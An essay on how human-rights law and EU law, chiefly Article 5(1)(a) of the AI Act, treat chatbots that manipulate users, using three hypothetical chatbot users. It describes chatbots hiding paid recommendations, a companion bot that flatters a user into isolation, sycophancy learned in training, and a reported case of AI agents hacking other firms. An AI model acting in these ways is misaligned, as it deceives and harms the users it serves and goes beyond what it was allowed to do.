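Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds most countries, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The outer part of this right covers acting on a belief, for example by worshipping or teaching, and governments may restrict it for reasons such as public safety. The inner part covers having or changing a belief. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, allows no restrictions on the inner part, and governments can't suspend it even in an emergency.

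The police may stop a religious procession from blocking a hospital entrance, but they may not punish anyone for the belief behind it. This protection is absolute partly because a thought harms nobody until someone acts on it, and the state can then deal with the act. Other freedoms also depend on freedom of thought, since free speech is worth little to people whose opinions the government has chosen for them.

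Judges long assumed that nobody could reach a person's thoughts. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, quotes a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1942 that even "the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Cheong thinks AI undermines this assumption. Cases about a thought alone are also rare, because governments usually punish people for something they have said or done, and courts can then decide the case under free speech or freedom of religion.

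Judges probably have another reason to avoid the right, because it is absolute. A court can allow a government to interfere with most rights if it has a good enough reason, but not with an absolute one. If a slanted writing suggestion violated Article 18, a school lesson or a public health campaign might violate it too, and no government could justify either. Courts may therefore reserve the right for extreme cases such as brainwashing. The treaty also binds governments, not companies, so a user can't rely on it to sue a chatbot's maker and would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her.

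### Is a new right needed?

No human-rights treaty recognises a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning control over one's own mental processes, but some lawyers and ethicists want to add one. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who coined the term, argued that nobody should be forced to use technologies that act directly on the brain, or stopped from using them if they harm no one else. The right would go further than freedom of thought by protecting how people think as well as what they think.

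Supporters of explicit protection say it is needed because the existing treaties date from a time when nobody could interfere with a brain directly. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed making it a crime to interfere severely with another person's mental integrity, which would apply to companies as well as governments. Others reply that freedom of thought already includes this protection and courts only need to apply it. Cheong similarly wants to revive the existing right to freedom of thought.

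The broader right could be hard to adopt because it would cover much more than AI. Casey Hardison, who was convicted in Britain of making LSD and other drugs, argued that human-rights law protected his control over his own mind, but the courts rejected his argument. A right to alter one's own thinking could also protect an adult who wants an AI to do most of her thinking for her, making limits on AI use harder to justify.

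The choice between the two rights matters less for chatbots than it seems, because a judge applying either one would have to decide which influences on a mind are wrongful, and neither right provides a test for that.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each element of the ban and recommend a narrow reading because the fines are so high. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

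The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works without the person's awareness, as when an image flashes by too quickly to notice. A manipulative one typically exploits a bias or weakness, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win the human approval that its training rewards. This could cover sycophancy. Users' knowledge of the influence is not a defence either, because *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. That is sensible, since warnings failed to protect people from slanted writing assistants.

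The technique must also aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, so a minor influence is not enough. Authorities normally consider how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but if the system tailors its messages to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques and intended distortion, and later amendments added the rest.

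The distortion has to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and how the AI might affect one's behaviour. Few chatbot users know that much about how the chatbot affects them. But the ban doesn't cover a change of mind that leads to no decision. If a chatbot persuades a man that the moon landings were faked and he does nothing about it, Article 5(1)(a) probably doesn't apply.

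Finally, significant harm must occur or be likely. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is. Each affected person must suffer a significant effect, so taking €2 from each of a million people would not be enough. The Commission does not list loss of autonomy as a harm, although protecting autonomy is a stated purpose of the ban. The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a separate condition.

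### Three chatbots

Ruth asks a chatbot where to invest her savings. It recommends a fund without telling her that the fund pays the chatbot's owner for every new customer. This is a deceptive technique, and it impairs Ruth's decision because she thinks the advice is impartial. The ban applies if she is likely to lose much of her savings. It would not apply if the chatbot had sold her an overpriced blender, because the harm would be too small. EU consumer law could still apply, because it doesn't require significant harm, only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The law therefore covers Ruth's case fairly well, provided that somebody discovers the payment.

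Omar talks every evening to a companion chatbot that praises him and agrees that his friends don't deserve him. He stops seeing them and becomes severely depressed. The European Commission says that an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, can cause the kind of harm the ban covers. It says the ban does not cover an app that is merely more engaging because it seems human, if the app isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The ban could therefore cover Omar's chatbot, though it would not if he had only become a little vain. The chatbot's maker might reply that the flattery was incidental and that it had taken reasonable precautions, which the Commission accepts as a defence.

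Helen, a housing adviser, uses an assistant that is accurate, cites its sources and flags uncertain answers. After three years, she can no longer assess a difficult case without it. Helen may have lost more of her ability to think for herself than Ruth or Omar, but the ban doesn't cover her assistant because the assistant uses no prohibited technique. The ban would apply if the company had trained the assistant to undermine her confidence with false warnings about working alone, and if serious harm were likely to follow.

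The Commission comes closer to treating a lost ability as harm when children are involved. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Commission includes reduced cognitive capacities and poor school results among the possible harms of an addictive children's game, but the ban applies only if the game exploits children's vulnerability. It seems right to keep Helen's assistant outside the ban, since the law would otherwise punish a company for reliably giving good answers.

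Political influence usually doesn't count as "significant harm" under the Act either. A slanted writing assistant may shift someone's view of fracking, but this doesn't usually injure her or cost her money. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that using personal profiles to target political messages could affect citizens significantly without meeting the Act's standard.

### Enforcement so far

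National authorities and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's bans on 2 August 2026, according to the International Business Times UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. The office oversees general-purpose models and the products their developers build on them, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, while national authorities handle most other systems. The office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August, concerned safety, security and copyright. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms.

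No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a). A few months is a short time to build one, so the lack of cases doesn't show that the ban is useless. The Commission has also opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm from manipulation, and the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This duty may prove more useful than the ban because the office could use its powers to assess how strongly a model influences people before anyone proves that a particular user was harmed.

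### Two broader approaches

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 7 requires countries that join to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of AI systems. Another provision concerns people's ability to form opinions freely in a democracy. Both can apply without a manipulative technique or significant harm, so a country could use them to justify helping people like Helen, for example by funding training without AI. But the convention largely lets each country choose its own measures, including how to deal with private companies, so Helen could not simply sue the assistant's maker for damages under Article 7.

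The EU's Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would be more specific. It would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a ban on "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive or manipulate consumers, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. Businesses that let an AI agent make purchases would have to ask customers whether they want to confirm every contract or only some, such as those above a certain price.

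The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called offering only an opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Other members want such features off by default, which would be better for people who want to keep control of their attention. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others objected to the whole idea in the public consultation, arguing that existing law already covers these harms.

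The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and there is no timetable. Even if they adopt it unchanged, it will mainly protect people as consumers. It might protect Ruth from hidden marketing and Omar from features that keep him online, but it doesn't seem to give Helen any reason to practise her job.

### Intent, time and proof

A ban on manipulation would be easy to escape if it required intent. Cheong therefore leaves intent out and defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user who isn't fully aware of it, including gradual and minor changes in belief. This definition helps researchers notice influence that nobody planned, but it is too broad for a ban, because hardly anyone is fully aware of how a conversation has affected them. The AI Act doesn't require intent either, but it limits the ban by requiring serious harm and by excusing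 incidental effects when the provider took precautions.

The Act is harder to apply to slow harm. Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, but Article 5(1)(a) still requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. Omar may never have decided to give up his friends. He declined one invitation because he was tired, then another because the chatbot was better company, and after a year the invitations stopped. A lawyer could treat this as a series of small decisions, but would struggle to show which ones the chatbot caused.

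Statistics can reveal an effect without identifying the people it harmed. Suppose that in an average year, 100 of every 1,000 people like Omar lose touch with their closest friend. Among 1,000 similar people who use his companion chatbot, 120 do. If the chatbot caused the difference, it accounts for about 20 of the 120 losses, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about one in six. If each user had to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused their loss, a court would reject all 120 claims. A regulator could still act on the extra 20, because the test under the AI Act is whether the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

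The company also has most of the evidence, including how it trained the chatbot and which version each person used. *AI and consumer protection* notes that consumers are often unaware that a business has tailored an advertisement or a price to them. They may therefore never suspect they have a claim. Regulators could require companies to preserve records and share anonymous samples with independent researchers, which would help more than asking each user to reconstruct a year of conversations.

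### Free expression

Freedom of expression includes the right to seek and receive information as well as to give it. If a law stopped chatbots from arguing persuasively, a voter could no longer ask one for the best case against her own party. Developers can also object to rules about what their systems may tell people or what warnings they must add. Cheong mentions compelled speech and the right to receive information as areas where older court decisions fit digital technology badly.

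A government with the power to punish wrongful influence could use it against its critics. A minister might call an opposition party's chatbot manipulative because it was changing people's minds, while protecting a government chatbot that did the same. Governments and companies can already shape chatbots' answers directly. Cheong describes media reports that ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, avoided criticising Chinese policies but readily criticised other countries.

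The gap in the EU's ban therefore has some value. A changed opinion is not enough to trigger the ban, so officials have less room to punish arguments they dislike. However, a company could nudge millions of people towards one view with little risk under Article 5(1)(a). A law that closed this gap would need safeguards at least as strong as those for newspapers, including independent courts and a rule that ministers cannot choose which opinions deserve protection.

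### Remedies that don't judge opinions

Legislators can avoid much of this conflict by regulating the relationship between a company and its users, whatever views the chatbot expresses. The least intrusive way is to require disclosure. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are AI, but this doesn't reveal who pays for a recommendation. A notice about the payment would help Ruth more, because she could discount the advice or ask someone else. Disclosure would help Omar less, because he already knows that his companion is a machine, and it wouldn't help Helen, because her assistant isn't hiding anything.

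Independent auditors could compare the opinions, purchases and unaided work of people who use different versions of a chatbot, without deciding which opinions are right. A change in opinions wouldn't prove that the chatbot was at fault, because one that explains vaccines well should move people towards the evidence. Someone would still have to judge whether the influence was justified. Publishing the results would therefore be safer than automatically fining companies for changing people's minds, and it would let schools and employers choose systems that leave people better at working alone.

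Cheong proposes professional ethics rules for developers and review boards for AI, modelled on the committees that review university experiments on people. Such a board could ask a company what it had tested and how it would notice harm. But if the company appointed all the members, they might be reluctant to delay a profitable product.

A duty of loyalty would require a chatbot's provider to put the user's interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. The scholar Courtney Radsch and others have proposed such obligations. Ruth's provider would break the duty by taking the secret payment, even if the fund turned out to be good, so she wouldn't have to prove serious harm. Omar's provider would break it if it trained the companion to discourage friendships because lonely users stay longer. A regulator could look for these conflicts in contracts and training goals without deciding what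 Omar should believe.

The duty is harder to apply to Helen, because she may sincerely want quick answers. A loyal assistant could ask whether she also wants to keep her skills, and then respect her reply. Legislators would have to make clear that loyalty doesn't mean agreeing with the user, or the duty would encourage flattery. They should also leave adults free to choose help that a regulator thinks is bad for them, so that the duty doesn't become another form of paternalism.

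Competition lets people leave an AI service they dislike. A law could require companies to let users take their conversation histories and settings to a rival, so that leaving doesn't mean starting again. Regulators could also block mergers that would leave most people with the same assistant, which might help preserve a variety of views. But Omar might leave one companion for another that praised him even more, and Helen could switch providers and still be unable to do her job without AI.
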